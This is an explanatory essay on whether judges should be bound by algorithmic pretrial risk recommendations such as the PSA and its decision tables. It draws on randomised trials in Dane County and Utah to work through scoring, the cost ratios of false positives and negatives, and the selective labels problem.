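# Whether Judges Should Follow Algorithmic Pretrial Risk Recommendations, and How Randomised Assignment Helps to Decide

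## What does a pretrial risk tool recommend, and what would it mean for a judge to be bound by it?

A pretrial risk assessment tool uses facts such as age and criminal record to score how likely an arrested person is to miss court or be arrested again before the case ends. American courts use these tools at the first appearance, which is the first hearing or file review after an arrest, where a judge sets the terms of release before trial. The most common tool, the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), usually comes with a local table that turns its scores into a recommendation. Judges have usually been free to disregard that recommendation. Whether they should keep that freedom, in all cases or only in some, depends on how good judges' decisions and the tools' recommendations are, and on what a binding rule would stop judges from deciding.

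### The first appearance

At this stage, no court has yet found the defendant guilty of the charge, and American law treats jail before trial as something to avoid unless release carries a serious risk. According to *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2022), judges ordinarily weigh the risk that the defendant will not return to court and the risk that the defendant will commit a new crime in the meantime. Arizona and Iowa direct judges to consider both, along with other factors, while the New York provision cited in the paper concerns only the risk of missed court dates.

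Dane County, Wisconsin, hosted a randomised trial of the PSA, and the researchers sat in on hearings there. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System* (Greiner, Halen and colleagues, 2020) describes hearings that began each weekday afternoon in a secure courtroom attached to the jail. A court commissioner, who does the work of a judge at this stage, presided. The defendant appeared in person but did not usually address the court. One prosecutor and one public defender handled almost all of the day's 20 to 40 cases, sometimes reading a file for the first time at the hearing. Each case typically took three to seven minutes.

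The commissioner had the charges, a police officer's sworn account of the incident, and a desktop computer for checking the defendant's Wisconsin court record. The prosecutor usually spoke about the charges and the record. The defender added whatever an assistant had learned in a short jail interview that morning: how long the defendant had lived in the county, and whether they had family nearby or a job. If the prosecutor agreed to release without payment, the commissioner usually ordered it.

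In practice, the judge could order either a signature bond or cash bail. Under a signature bond, the defendant pays nothing and promises to return. The county may claim a stated sum if the defendant breaks the terms, but it rarely tried to collect. Under cash bail, the defendant must deposit the stated amount with the court before release. Wisconsin has no commercial bail bond companies to put up the money for a fee. State law also provided a way to hold someone without bail, but it was so burdensome that Greiner and colleagues found no record of anyone trying to use it.

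Neither order determines whether the defendant spends that night in jail. Some defendants pay their cash bail and leave. Others receive a signature bond but stay in jail because immigration authorities have asked the jail to hold them or because the arrest broke the terms of their probation. Commissioners also knew that a high bail amount might well keep a defendant in jail until the case ended. A recommendation of cash bail is therefore a recommendation about which order to issue, not about whether to detain the defendant, which depends largely on the defendant's savings.

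Procedures elsewhere can be quite different. In the four Utah counties that Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026) studied in *Triage Score*, the judge made the first decision alone, online, from paper files, with no hearing and no lawyers. Utah judges also had more orders to choose from: release on own recognizance (the local name for release without cash bail), low cash bail, high cash bail, and remand (jail with no option to pay).

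### From a criminal record to a score

The foundation now called Arnold Ventures paid for the development of the PSA. According to the Laura and John Arnold Foundation's *Public Safety Assessment* (2016), researchers examined 1.5 million cases from about 300 American jurisdictions and picked the nine factors that best predicted three outcomes. Failure to appear (FTA) means a missed court date, which the Dane County trial counted only if the court issued a warrant. New criminal activity (NCA) means a new arrest or citation before the case ends, and new violent criminal activity (NVCA) means one for a violent offence. The last two names promise more than the data hold, since an arrest does not prove a crime. APPR's *How the PSA Works*, the current official description, uses "new criminal arrest" instead. (APPR, or Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research, is the national initiative that now guides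 courts in using the tool.)

Eight of the nine factors concern the current charge and the defendant's history with the courts. The ninth is age. Race and gender do not enter, and nobody needs to interview the defendant. Each factor adds a fixed number of points to one or more of three totals:

| Fact about the defendant | FTA points | NCA points | NVCA points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 22 or younger | – | 2 | – |
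| Current charge is violent | – | – | 2, or 3 if aged 20 or younger |
| Another charge pending at arrest | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Any prior conviction | 1 | – | 1 |
| Prior misdemeanor conviction | – | 1 | – |
| Prior felony conviction | – | 1 | – |
| Prior violent convictions | – | 1 for one or two, 2 for more | 1 for one or two, 2 for more |
| Missed court dates in past two years | 2 for one, 4 for more | 1 for one, 2 for more | – |
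| Missed court date before that | 1 | – | – |
| Prior sentence to incarceration | – | 2 | – |
| Highest possible total | 7 | 13 | 7 |

A second step converts the FTA and NCA totals into scores from 1 to 6, using the rules given in *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2021). For FTA, a total of 0 becomes a score of 1, 1 becomes 2, 2 becomes 3, 3–4 becomes 4, 5–6 becomes 5, and 7 becomes 6. For NCA, a total of 0 becomes a score of 1, 1–2 becomes 2, 3–4 becomes 3, 5–6 becomes 4, 7–8 becomes 5, and 9–13 becomes 6. The violence total is converted into a yes-or-no flag, which is raised at four points or more.

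Take an invented defendant, aged 30, arrested for shoplifting. He has another case pending and one misdemeanor conviction, for which he served no time, and he missed a court date last year. His FTA total is 1 for the pending case, 1 for the conviction and 2 for the missed date, which makes 4 points and a score of 4. His NCA total is 3 for the pending case, 1 for the conviction and 1 for the missed date, which makes 5 points and again a score of 4. On violence he has 2 points and no flag. (Courts may not do this by hand. APPR's *PSA Requirements* (2022) insist on automated scoring to avoid slips, and on a report that lists all nine factor results and keeps the three scores separate.)

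A score of 4 ranks this man as riskier than people who score 3 and less risky than people who score 5, but it is not a probability. In the places where researchers developed and tested the PSA, people who scored 1 on both scales succeeded on release about 90% of the time. However, APPR's *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix* warns that a county adopting the tool does not know its own rate for any score until it has collected local data.

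### From a score to a recommendation

The recommendation comes from the Decision-Making Framework (DMF), not from the PSA itself. The DMF is a table that each jurisdiction draws up to suit its laws, resources and tolerance for risk. Dane County's DMF recommended cash bail for any defendant who had been extradited, faced one of several serious violent charges, or had the violence flag, regardless of the other scores. For everyone else, it recommended a signature bond if the FTA and NCA scores were both below 5, and cash bail otherwise.

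The shoplifter, who scores 4 on both scales, gets a recommendation of a signature bond, but he is close to the cutoff for cash bail. One more missed court date, five years ago, would raise his FTA total to 5 and his FTA score to 5, and the recommendation would switch to cash bail. Being 22 instead of 30 would also switch it, by adding two NCA points. A felony conviction on top of the misdemeanor would not change the recommendation, because 6 NCA points still convert to a score of 4. If the county had set the limit at 4 instead of 5, the recommendation would be cash bail for the same record and the same estimated risk.

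A recommendation therefore combines a score with a cut-off. The score is a prediction that researchers can check against what released defendants go on to do. The cut-off is a judgment about how much risk a community will accept to spare people cash bail, which can't be made from court records alone.

The second ingredient can vary widely between jurisdictions. Arizona's table, in the Laura and John Arnold Foundation's *PSA Decision Making Framework* (2015), adds the FTA and NCA scores together. A sum of 2 to 5 means release with no special conditions, sums of 6, 7 and 8 mean three rising levels of conditions, and 9 or more generally means the maximum conditions. Compare the shoplifter with a second invented defendant, aged 40, who has no convictions and no open case but missed two court dates last year and one long ago. She scores 5 on FTA and 2 on NCA. Dane County's table would give the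 shoplifter the signature bond and her the cash bail. Arizona's would put the shoplifter, with a sum of 8, on stricter conditions than her, with a sum of 7 (leaving aside the charges for which Arizona raises the level by one). Given the same scores, the two tables therefore differ in which defendant gets the easier terms, as well as in how severe the terms are.

The tables also vary within states. Utah Courts' *Decision-Making Frameworks (DMFs) by County* lists customised tables for Davis, Salt Lake, Weber and several other counties beside a standard one. In Dane County, Jason Hanson, the commissioner who heard most of the cases, liked the scores and called the PSA the best tool he had, but he doubted that the table was based on evidence. He suspected that it came out of a debate about community standards that people may have had too little time to prepare for. That seems a fair description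 of such a table, and it affects how much deference the table deserves.

Wisconsin law at the time allowed a commissioner to set bail only at the amount needed to secure the defendant's return to court, yet a high NCA score was enough by itself to produce a recommendation of cash bail. Hanson could discount this part of the output, but a commissioner bound by the table would have to follow it.

In APPR's *Responsible Use of the PSA*, the tool's sponsors now call the DMF outdated and urge courts to replace it with a Release Conditions Matrix, which matches scores to reminders, check-ins and similar conditions after a judge has decided on release. They oppose automatic increases for serious charges and any matrix that recommends detention or cash bail. The trials in Dane County and Utah tested the older arrangement, so their results concern a kind of recommendation that the sponsors no longer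 endorse, though the underlying scores are the same.

### Degrees of binding

Between ignoring a tool and obeying it lie several arrangements, and Dane County alone supplied examples of most of them.

In the weakest form of guidance, the judge receives the scores and the facts behind them but no recommended order. Judge Nicholas McNamara treated the printout roughly this way when he reviewed bail later in a case. He read the FTA and NCA scores and the history of missed dates and arrests, and paid little attention to the DMF.

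Advice adds a recommended order, which the judge may accept, modify or ignore. In Dane County, the DMF was formally advice of this kind. Such advice can affect the outcome of a close case without changing the clear ones. Urban Milwaukee's *Algorithms Can Decide Pre-Trial Jail* reports the hearing of a 27-year-old man with an FTA score of 4, an NCA score of 3 and no violence flag. The prosecutor's office asked for $300 in cash. The commissioner thought it "a close call" and ordered a signature bond, as recommended.

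A court can discourage departures from the recommendation by asking for reasons. Dane County's commissioner often asked the lawyers to explain why they wanted something other than what the printout recommended. A formal rule can instead require the judge to give written reasons for any override, meaning a decision that departs from the recommendation. The judge keeps the same legal power, but in a hearing of three to seven minutes, having to write reasons may deter overrides.

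With a presumption, the recommendation stands unless something in the case justifies a departure. Some American laws have made the recommendation a default in this sense. APPR also labels the conditions in its matrix "presumptive", but in a much milder sense. They are a starting point, and the judge should depart from them whenever other facts about the person or the case warrant it.

The last degree is automatic action, in which the recommendation takes effect without a judge. Dane County's tool was advisory, but its supervision recommendations came close to this. Commissioners who referred a defendant to the county's Pretrial Services office rarely if ever named a level of supervision. When they didn't, the office applied the level in the DMF wherever the case had a printout.

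Under a strictly binding rule, the recommendation becomes the decision, and the outcome is the same whether a judge signs the order or a computer issues it. The judge cannot consider anything outside the nine factors and the table, such as the police account, the victim's fears, the defendant's new job, or the fact that a missed court date was due to a hospital stay. The rule also stops the judge's mood, haste and private theories about defendants from affecting the decision. The case for or against such a rule depends largely on whether excluding that information does more harm than excluding these influences does good.

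### Three systems and two questions

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) compares three ways of deciding. Under "judge alone", the judge decides without seeing the tool's recommendation. Under "judge with tool", the judge sees the recommendation and then decides. Under "tool alone", the recommendation is the decision. The Dane County trial used only the first two, but clerks calculated the recommendation in every case, even when the judge did not see it, so the researchers know what order each defendant would have received under tool alone.

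"Tool alone" means the judge follows the recommendation in every case. A binding rule can also cover only some cases and leave the rest to the judge. For instance, a county might require release without cash bail whenever the table recommends it, and let the judge decide freely when the table recommends cash. This rule could never force cash bail on anyone, so its risks would differ from those of a rule that binds in both directions. A partial rule has to specify beforehand which cases it covers, by the scores, the charge or some other recorded fact, because if the judge can choose when to follow it, the rule is only advice.

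Whether to show judges the recommendation and whether to make them follow it are separate questions. To answer the first, we compare a judge alone with a judge who sees the recommendation. To answer the second, we compare the tool alone with whichever of those two a court would otherwise use. Some invented figures show how the answers can differ, counting all mistakes alike for simplicity. Suppose that in 100 cases a judge alone makes 30 mistakes and the tool would make 20. If the judge glances at the recommendation and changes nothing, showing it makes no difference, but requiring her to follow it would prevent 10 mistakes. Now suppose that the tool would make 40 mistakes, but the judge notices old warrants on the printout that she had overlooked, and her own mistakes fall from 30 to 25. Showing her the recommendation helps, but requiring her to follow it would raise the number of mistakes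 from 25 to 40.

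## How can following and not following be given values that can be compared?

Few people would say that a needless bail order and a missed court date are equally harmful. To compare a judge with a tool, we therefore have to count the two kinds of mistake separately and decide how much weight to give each, even though counting all mistakes alike would make the arithmetic simpler.

### Four possible results

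Whether an order was a mistake depends on what the defendant would do if released without cash bail. Ben-Michael and colleagues treat this as the baseline outcome, written Y(0). It equals 1 if the defendant would miss court (or, in a separate analysis, face a new arrest) and 0 otherwise. Defendants who get cash bail have a baseline outcome too, although nobody observes it. Setting the baseline outcome against the order gives four possible results, each with its own loss:

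| | Release without cash bail | Cash bail |
|---|---|---|
| Would cause no trouble, Y(0) = 0 | Correct release: loss 0 | False positive: loss ℓ |
| Would miss court or face a new arrest, Y(0) = 1 | False negative: loss 1 | Correct cash bail: loss 0 |

The loss from a false negative is set to 1 as the unit, so the loss from a false positive, ℓ, is the ratio of the two losses. If ℓ is 2, one needless bail order is as bad as two missed court dates, and if ℓ is 0.25, four needless bail orders are as bad as one missed court date.

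The expected loss of a decision system is

R = (share of false negatives) + ℓ × (share of false positives)

Both shares are fractions of all defendants, not of those released or those given bail. A lower R is better. The formula works for the judge alone, the judge with the tool, the tool alone, and any other rule that picks an order for every defendant.

### An invented example

Suppose that 20 of 100 defendants would miss court if released without cash bail. The judge sets cash bail for 25 people, 8 of whom would have missed court, so the other 17 are false positives. The remaining 12 people who would miss court are released without cash bail and are false negatives. Following the tool would mean cash bail for 35 people, 11 of whom would have missed court, with 24 false positives and 9 false negatives. The table shows the loss per 100 defendants and includes two crude rules for comparison.

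| System | False negatives | False positives | Loss at ℓ = 0.1 | Loss at ℓ = 0.25 | Loss at ℓ = 0.45 | Loss at ℓ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 12 | 17 | 13.7 | 16.25 | 19.65 | 29 |
| Tool | 9 | 24 | 11.4 | 15 | 19.8 | 33 |
| Release everyone | 20 | 0 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Cash bail for everyone | 0 | 80 | 8 | 20 | 36 | 80 |

The judge has the lower, and so better, total at ℓ = 1 (29 against the tool's 33), but the tool has the lower total at ℓ = 0.25 (15 against 16.25), even though the defendants and the orders are the same. The totals are equal when 12 + 17ℓ = 9 + 24ℓ, so ℓ = 3/7, or about 0.43. The tool is better below that value because it misses fewer people who would skip court, and the judge is better above it because she sets bail needlessly for fewer people.

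But releasing everyone without cash bail scores 20 at ℓ = 1, well below both. Someone who compared only the judge with the tool would conclude that the court should keep the judge's decisions, when by the same measure it would do better to stop ordering cash bail. In this example, the judge is the best of the four options only when ℓ is between about 0.43 and 0.47. Every comparison between a judge and a tool should therefore include releasing everyone.

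### The break-even rule

The same losses show when cash bail makes sense for a single defendant. Let p be the chance that this person would miss court if released without it. Release then has an expected loss of p × 1, and cash bail has an expected loss of (1 − p) × ℓ. Cash bail has the lower loss if

(1 − p) × ℓ < p, which means p > ℓ/(1 + ℓ).

The chance of misconduct has to exceed 20% at ℓ = 0.25, 50% at ℓ = 1, and 80% at ℓ = 4.

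This explains the results in the example. Of the 25 people for whom the judge set cash bail, 8 (32%) would have missed court, compared with 20% of all defendants. The judge therefore has some skill at picking out risky people, but at ℓ = 1 more than half of the group would have to be people who would miss court for bail to be worthwhile. Following the tool instead of the judge adds a net ten bail orders and catches three more people who would miss court. That is 30% of the added orders, which is the break-even chance at ℓ = 3/7.

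We can also use the rule to work out ℓ from a county's cut-off. A county that orders cash bail whenever the chance of a missed court date exceeds 30% has implicitly set ℓ at 3/7. Dane County set its cut-offs by score, so it would need to know how often people with each score miss court to work out the ℓ it had chosen.

The loss table favours cash bail by assigning zero loss when it is correct, which treats a jail stay as harmless if the defendant would otherwise have missed court. If we instead count a loss of ℓ for everyone who gets cash bail, the break-even chance of misconduct rises from ℓ/(1 + ℓ) to ℓ. At ℓ = 0.25, it rises from 20% to 25%. At ℓ = 1, even certain misconduct would no longer justify cash bail.

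The zero also applies whether or not bail would have prevented the misconduct. If a defendant pays and then misses court, the loss table still counts the order as correct. *Simple rules for complex decisions* (2017) reports on a jurisdiction where 9% of defendants given bail failed to appear, compared with 15% of those released on their own recognizance. The two groups differ in other ways, so the gap does not measure the effect of bail. Ben-Michael and colleagues acknowledge that the right order may depend on what the defendant would do under each option, but note that losses that include bail's effect generally require stronger assumptions.

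### Putting a price on each mistake

A false positive can do a defendant slight or serious harm. Someone who pays bail at once loses the use of the money for a while, or loses a fee if a bail bond company puts it up. Someone who can't pay stays in jail and may lose wages, a job or a home. The family loses income and care, and the public pays for the jail bed. In the cases in *Simple rules for complex decisions*, only 45% of defendants given bail eventually got out before trial. The harm from a false negative varies even more, from a wasted hearing slot to a serious injury.

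The most detailed attempt to price both sides comes from Baughman (2017), in *Costs of Pretrial Detention*, who collected other researchers' estimates and converted them to 2014 dollars. The daily costs of holding one person included:

- $85 in lost income
- $84 for strain on marriages
- $83 for running the jail
- $30 in welfare payments to the family
- $22 in lost federal and state tax
- $11 for lost freedom
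- $11 for the risk of sexual assault
- $5 for childcare

These items add up to $331 a day, not counting one-off losses of housing and belongings in longer stays. The total is rough because lost income and lost tax are partly the same money, and because the formula printed beside the marriage figure gives about $48, not $84.

At $331 a day, a month in jail costs about $9,900. Dividing that by Baughman's low and high prices for different kinds of misconduct gives the cost ratio for a false positive that leads to 30 days in jail:

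| Misconduct if released | Price of one incident | Cost ratio ℓ | Break-even chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed court date | $409 to $518 | 24 to 19 | 96% to 95% |
| Larceny (theft) | $580 to $3,839 | 17 to 2.6 | 94% to 72% |
| Burglary | $2,192 to $44,875 | 4.5 to 0.22 | 82% to 18% |
| Assault | $14,715 to $158,250 | 0.67 to 0.06 | 40% to 6% |

At these prices, a month in jail to prevent one missed court date is almost never worthwhile. For ℓ to be as low as 0.25 in the invented example, the average false positive could cost no more than about $130, which is less than the price of half a day in jail. ℓ could be that low if nearly everyone pays quickly, or if a community values court attendance at far more than $518. Whether a month in jail is worthwhile to prevent an assault depends heavily on which published price we believe.

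Few defendants come close to the higher thresholds. Baughman used records of felony arrests in large American counties to estimate that the average defendant had an 11% chance of a new felony arrest if released. About nine in ten had a chance of 20% or less. Detaining a defendant cost $40,300 on average, and releasing one cost $19,500, including the expected cost of new crimes. But some defendants cost more to release than to detain, so an average can't settle individual cases. *Binary Choice under Asymmetric Loss in a Data-Rich Environment* (2020) uses Baughman's prices to let the cost of each mistake vary with the characteristics of the case, instead of applying one ratio to everyone.

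The figure of $11 for a day of freedom looks particularly doubtful. It comes from *Optimal Bail and the Value of Freedom* (Abrams and Rohlfs, 2011), which used a randomised bail experiment in Philadelphia to estimate that a typical defendant would pay roughly $1,000 for 90 days of freedom. Abrams and Rohlfs inferred this from defendants' decisions about whether to post bail. But a defendant who has only $200 can't pay $1,000, however much he values his freedom, so the estimate partly reflects how much money defendants have.

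Stevenson and Mayson (2022), in *Pretrial Detention and the Value of Liberty*, asked people to imagine themselves as both a jail detainee and a crime victim, and to answer questions such as how much time in jail would be as bad as a burglary. The median respondent considered one day in jail as bad as a burglary, three days as bad as a robbery and a month as bad as an aggravated assault. Answers were similar across race, gender and class, and among people who had been to jail or been victims of crime. The study did not use dollar values. In *Virtually no one is dangerous enough to justify jail*, published in The Appeal, Stevenson and Mayson explain that dollar values can distort such comparisons because what a dollar means to someone depends on their finances.

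The two methods give very different values. If a day in jail is as bad as a burglary, then at Baughman's burglary prices it is worth roughly 200 to 4,000 times the $11. Comparing a month in jail with one aggravated assault gives a cost ratio of 1, which is above the table's entire range for assault even though the survey leaves out the public's costs.

Stevenson and Mayson also count the harm of jail for every detainee, including those who would have offended, so they conclude that a month in jail is justified only if it is expected to prevent harm at least as great as a serious assault. They cite a study of another risk tool in which even the highest-risk group had only a 2.5% chance of arrest for a violent offence within a month. A court would have to jail forty such people for a month to prevent one such arrest.

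I would treat these survey answers with some caution, because the jail stays are imagined and the answers do not cover cash bail that a defendant pays within the hour. I would still give them more weight than the $11, because they do not depend on what the respondent can afford.

Daily prices also leave out losses that continue after release. *Evaluating the Costs and Benefits of Pretrial Detention and Release* (Severson, Ferguson and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate by the economists Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang that detained people lose $30,000 on average in earnings and social benefits. By comparison, thirty days of lost income at Baughman's rate comes to about $2,550. In *Toward an Optimal Bail System*, Yang (2017) warns that some of the costs and benefits have no rigorous estimates, but argues that a partial analysis can already help judges and policymakers. These problems make a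 single precise value of ℓ hard to defend, so a range is better, with separate ratios for missed court dates, new arrests and violent offences.

### Who chooses the cost ratio?

More accurate values would narrow the range, but someone would still have to decide how much one person's liberty counts against another's safety. American constitutional law permits pretrial detention when the government's interest in safety "outweighs" the individual's interest in liberty. As Stevenson and Mayson point out, it provides no method for weighing these interests, so each jurisdiction that authorises detention, and each court that orders it, has to decide how much weight to give them.

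A legislature can settle part of the question by limiting which harms may be considered in setting bail. Because Wisconsin tied the amount of bail to the defendant's return to court, a commissioner in Dane County could not justify a higher amount by the cost of a possible new crime, however high an economist's estimate of that cost. Within such limits, the people who draft a county's recommendation table choose a ratio when they choose its cut-offs.

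Where the table is only advice, each judge can apply a different ratio without stating it. Baughman describes counties that released fewer than 5% of defendants and others that released more than 90%, even for the same types of charges in similar neighbourhoods. Differences in the evidence may explain part of that spread, but different views about how bad each mistake is probably explain some of it too. A binding rule would replace the judges' ratios with the one built into the table. This would make decisions more consistent, but it would also move a moral choice from judges to the table's drafters, who may not have realised they were making it.

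Stevenson and Mayson argue that because the law forbids punishment before trial, whoever chooses the number must count the harm to a detainee in full, even if the detainee is probably guilty. They admit that this conflicts with a strong intuition, especially when the defendant has credibly threatened someone. Others reject the trade-off entirely and hold that the state may never jail a responsible adult just to prevent a future crime, which means that no finite value of ℓ is high enough for them.

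Researchers have no authority to choose the ratio either, but they can show how their results change with it. Ben-Michael and colleagues do this when they report that the Dane County data on new arrests favour the judge alone over the tool alone once ℓ reaches 1.78. A study that reports only accuracy sets ℓ at 1, usually implicitly. In the invented example, the judge is right in 71 cases and the tool in 67, while releasing everyone would be right in 80. The tool would be the better choice if ℓ were 0.25, but readers can't work that out from those figures, because the judge's 29 mistakes might all be needless bail orders, or as many as 20 might be missed court dates. If a study gives the number of each, readers can apply whatever ratio they think is right.

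## Why are court records not enough, and what does random assignment add?

The loss formula needs counts of both kinds of mistake, but court records supply only one. When a judge releases someone without cash bail, the court later learns whether that person missed a hearing or faced a new arrest. When a judge orders cash bail, nobody learns what would have happened without it, so the baseline outcome is missing for the people the judge thought risky. Researchers call this the selective labels problem.

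### What the records leave out

In the earlier invented example, the judge released 75 of 100 defendants without cash bail, and the court files would record that 12 of them missed court. The example also stipulated that 8 of the 25 defendants given cash bail would have missed court without it, but no file contains that number. From the files alone, she could have made anywhere from no needless bail orders, if all 25 would have missed court, to 25, if none would have. Together with the 12 released defendants who missed court, her mistakes could total anywhere from 12 to 37.

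Releasing everyone would also have led to between 12 and 37 mistakes. That policy would have been better than the judge's decisions if 12 or fewer of the 25 would have missed court, and worse if 13 or more would have. So we can't even tell from the records whether she did better than a court that never orders cash bail.

Some of the 25 may pay bail and go home, and the court will record whether they come back. But with their own money at stake, they may behave differently than they would if released on only a promise to return.

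The size of the gap depends on how often judges order cash bail. In the Dane County data that Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed, the judge ordered it in about a quarter of the cases decided without the tool. In Utah, judges deciding without the tool released about 18% of defendants without cash bail, so the baseline outcome is missing for more than four in five.

The gap is also one-sided. D'Amour encountered the same problem while consulting for a microlending company, as described in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (2025). Repayment records showed whether borrowers defaulted on loans that an officer approved and an algorithm would have refused, but there were no such records when the officer refused a loan that the algorithm would have approved. Similarly, court records contain evidence about a tool's recommendation when it recommended cash bail and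 the judge released the person, but none when it recommended release and the judge imposed cash bail. According to Imai and colleagues, 53% of the Utah cases decided without the tool were of this second kind.

### Why overrides mislead

Comparing cases where the judge followed the tool with cases where the judge overrode it is not a reliable way around the gap. In an invented example, the tool recommends cash bail for 100 defendants with identical scores. The judge overrides the recommendation for 40 of them, and only 4 of those 40 (10%) miss court. From this result, the tool appears to recommend bail for people who would nearly always come back.

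But suppose she released those 40 because their lawyers could point to a job and a family nearby. The other 60 had neither, and 24 of them (40%) would have missed court. The true rate for the whole group is then 28%, almost three times the 10% among those she released. If she had instead picked the 40 at random, the court's files would look the same, but 10% would be a fair estimate for all 100.

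Judges often base their decisions on information that also predicts the outcome. In Dane County, this information could come from the police account or what the lawyers said, and Imai and colleagues did not have all of it when they analysed the trial.

Raw results from Utah show that such a comparison can be explained in several ways. Among defendants whose judges saw the tool's recommendation to release them, 11.8% of those released without cash bail had a new arrest or citation within two years, compared with 14.8% of those given cash bail. The judges may have spotted the riskier people. Bail may also have caused some defendants to lose their jobs and made new offences more likely, in which case fewer than 14.8% would have had a new arrest or citation if released without it. Or bail may have kept some of them in jail for part of the two years, when they could not have a new arrest, in which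 case the rate without bail would have been higher than 14.8%.

Researchers can reduce the problem by comparing defendants whose records look alike, but this works only if the records contain everything that influenced both the judge's decision and the outcome. Utah comes unusually close to meeting this condition because its judges held no hearing and Imai and colleagues obtained the judges' files, including the officers' written accounts of the arrests. They could therefore plausibly assume that any remaining differences between decisions were unrelated to how the defendants would behave. That assumption would be much harder to defend if lawyers had spoken at a hearing.

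### Leaving the printout to chance

A trial can avoid the problem by randomising whether the judge gets the printout, rather than what the judge decides. In Dane County, a clerk numbered cases in order of arrival, and court staff gave the judge the printout only if the number was even. Only the clerk knew which numbers were coming up, so prosecutors could not time a case to get or avoid a printout. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) suggests that randomly varying whether a decision-maker gets a tool's information "may be the ideal" trial of such a tool.

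The judge remains free to use any information and to decide for any reason, good or bad. Ben-Michael and colleagues don't need to assume that they know her reasons. They need four other conditions:

- Chance assignment: whether a case gets a printout is unrelated to what the tool recommends, what the judge would do with or without it, and how the defendant would behave.
- Overlap: every kind of case has some chance of getting a printout and some chance of not getting one. In Dane County, both chances were one half.
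- No spillover: a printout in one case does not change the judge's decision in another.
- An effect only through the decision: with the same order from the judge, the defendant behaves the same way whether or not there was a printout.

The numbering of cases ensures that the first two conditions hold. The other two depend on how people behave during the experiment. For example, a judge who tells a defendant that the computer rated him high risk could change the defendant's behaviour even if the judge's order stays the same.

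In Dane County, such an effect could arise in a more ordinary way, through supervision. Pretrial Services usually followed the printout's recommendation on supervision, so two people with the same signature bond might be supervised differently if only one of them had a printout. Imai and colleagues mention release conditions as a possible breach of the fourth assumption, but leave a fuller treatment to later work.

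### An exact difference between two unknown losses

Suppose a trial has 1,000 cases in each arm, and "misconduct" means a missed court date. Without the tool, the judge releases 750 people without cash bail, of whom 600 appear in court and 150 do not. With the tool, she releases 760 without cash bail, of whom 620 appear and 140 do not.

The false negatives can be counted directly. They fall from 150 to 140. The false positives are hidden among the 250 people given cash bail in one arm and the 240 in the other. But everyone who would cause no trouble must be in one of two places: either the judge released them, which makes them a correct release, or she ordered cash bail, which makes them a false positive. If q is the share of defendants who would cause no trouble, then in each arm

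correct releases + false positives = q.

Nobody knows q. But because chance divided the cases, it is the same in both arms, apart from sampling error. Subtracting one arm from the other therefore removes it:

change in false positives = −(change in correct releases).

Per 1,000 cases, the judge makes 20 more correct releases with the tool, so she must make 20 fewer needless bail orders. She also makes 10 fewer false negatives, so her mistakes fall by 30 in total.

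The two arms do limit the range of q. At least 620 people per 1,000 would cause no trouble, because that many caused none in the arm with the tool. At most 850 would cause none, because 150 missed court in the arm without the tool. The next table shows what three values in that range would imply.

| Would cause no trouble, per 1,000 | False positives, judge alone | False positives, judge with tool | All mistakes, judge alone | All mistakes, judge with tool |
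|---|---|---|---|---|
| 620 | 20 | 0 | 170 | 140 |
| 700 | 100 | 80 | 250 | 220 |
| 850 | 250 | 230 | 400 | 370 |

The judge alone might make 170 mistakes or 400, but the tool saves 30 in every row. To allow for mistakes of unequal weight, we multiply the false positives by ℓ:

change in loss = (change in false negatives) − ℓ × (change in correct releases).

In this example, the change in loss is −10 − 20ℓ per 1,000 cases. The tool reduces the loss by 15 at ℓ = 0.25, by 30 at ℓ = 1 and by 50 at ℓ = 2. This calculation uses the first theorem of Ben-Michael and colleagues without its adjustment for differences between defendants.

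D’Amour shows that the same result can be written using two figures that evaluators of such systems already tend to report, the failure rate and the release rate:

change in loss = (1 + ℓ) × (change in false negatives) − ℓ × (change in releases).

This version is convenient when a tool leads the judge to release more people and misconduct rises too. Suppose that with the tool the judge released 40 more people per 1,000 and 8 more people missed court. The change in loss would be 8(1 + ℓ) − 40ℓ, or 8 − 32ℓ, which favours the tool if ℓ is above 0.25. The same threshold applies to a net increase in releases as to a single release. Here the extra misconduct is 20% of the extra releases, and at ℓ = 0.25 releasing one defendant breaks even if the chance of misconduct is 20%.

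The subtraction fails if the printout changes defendants' behaviour directly, rather than through the judge's orders. For example, the tool might have no effect on those orders, while closer supervision in the cases with a printout gets 10 more people per 1,000 to court. False negatives would fall by 10 and apparent correct releases would rise by 10, so the formula would show 20 mistakes prevented by the tool. Ten of those are needless bail orders that the judge supposedly avoided, although she gave the same orders in both arms. The supervision may well have been useful, but the formula would wrongly count its effect as better judgment.

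### How many cases a trial needs

"Exact" means that enough data would determine the difference precisely. A real trial still has sampling error, which we can calculate using the score that Ben-Michael and colleagues give each case. The score is 1 if the judge releases the defendant and misconduct follows, −ℓ if she releases the defendant and no misconduct follows, and 0 if she orders cash bail. The difference between the two arms' average scores is the difference in loss.

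With the invented numbers and ℓ = 1, the estimate of 30 mistakes avoided per 1,000 cases has a margin of error of about 64, so the tool might have avoided 94 mistakes or added 34. The trial would need about 9,400 cases in each arm to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement of this size at the usual 5% significance level. The published interim analysis of Dane County had 1,891 cases in total. At similar rates of release and misconduct, a trial of that size would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference were at least about 95 mistakes per 1,000. Adjusting for defendants' records would somewhat reduce both the number of cases needed and the smallest detectable difference. Such a trial could still find no significant difference even if the tool had an effect that a busy court would care about.

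### A judge who learns from the trial

If taking part in a trial changes how a judge decides, adding more cases would not help. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, argue that a judge who sees the tool's recommendations in only some cases may behave differently from one who always sees them. Because people like to decide consistently, a judge who gets a recommendation in half her cases might ignore it to treat everyone alike, or she might apply what she has learned from it to the other half.

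A judge who sees the tool's printouts in some cases may apply what she learns from them to the cases she decides without it. For example, she may learn to look up old missed court dates and then do so in every case. Her decisions would improve in both arms of the trial, so the trial would underestimate the tool's benefit.

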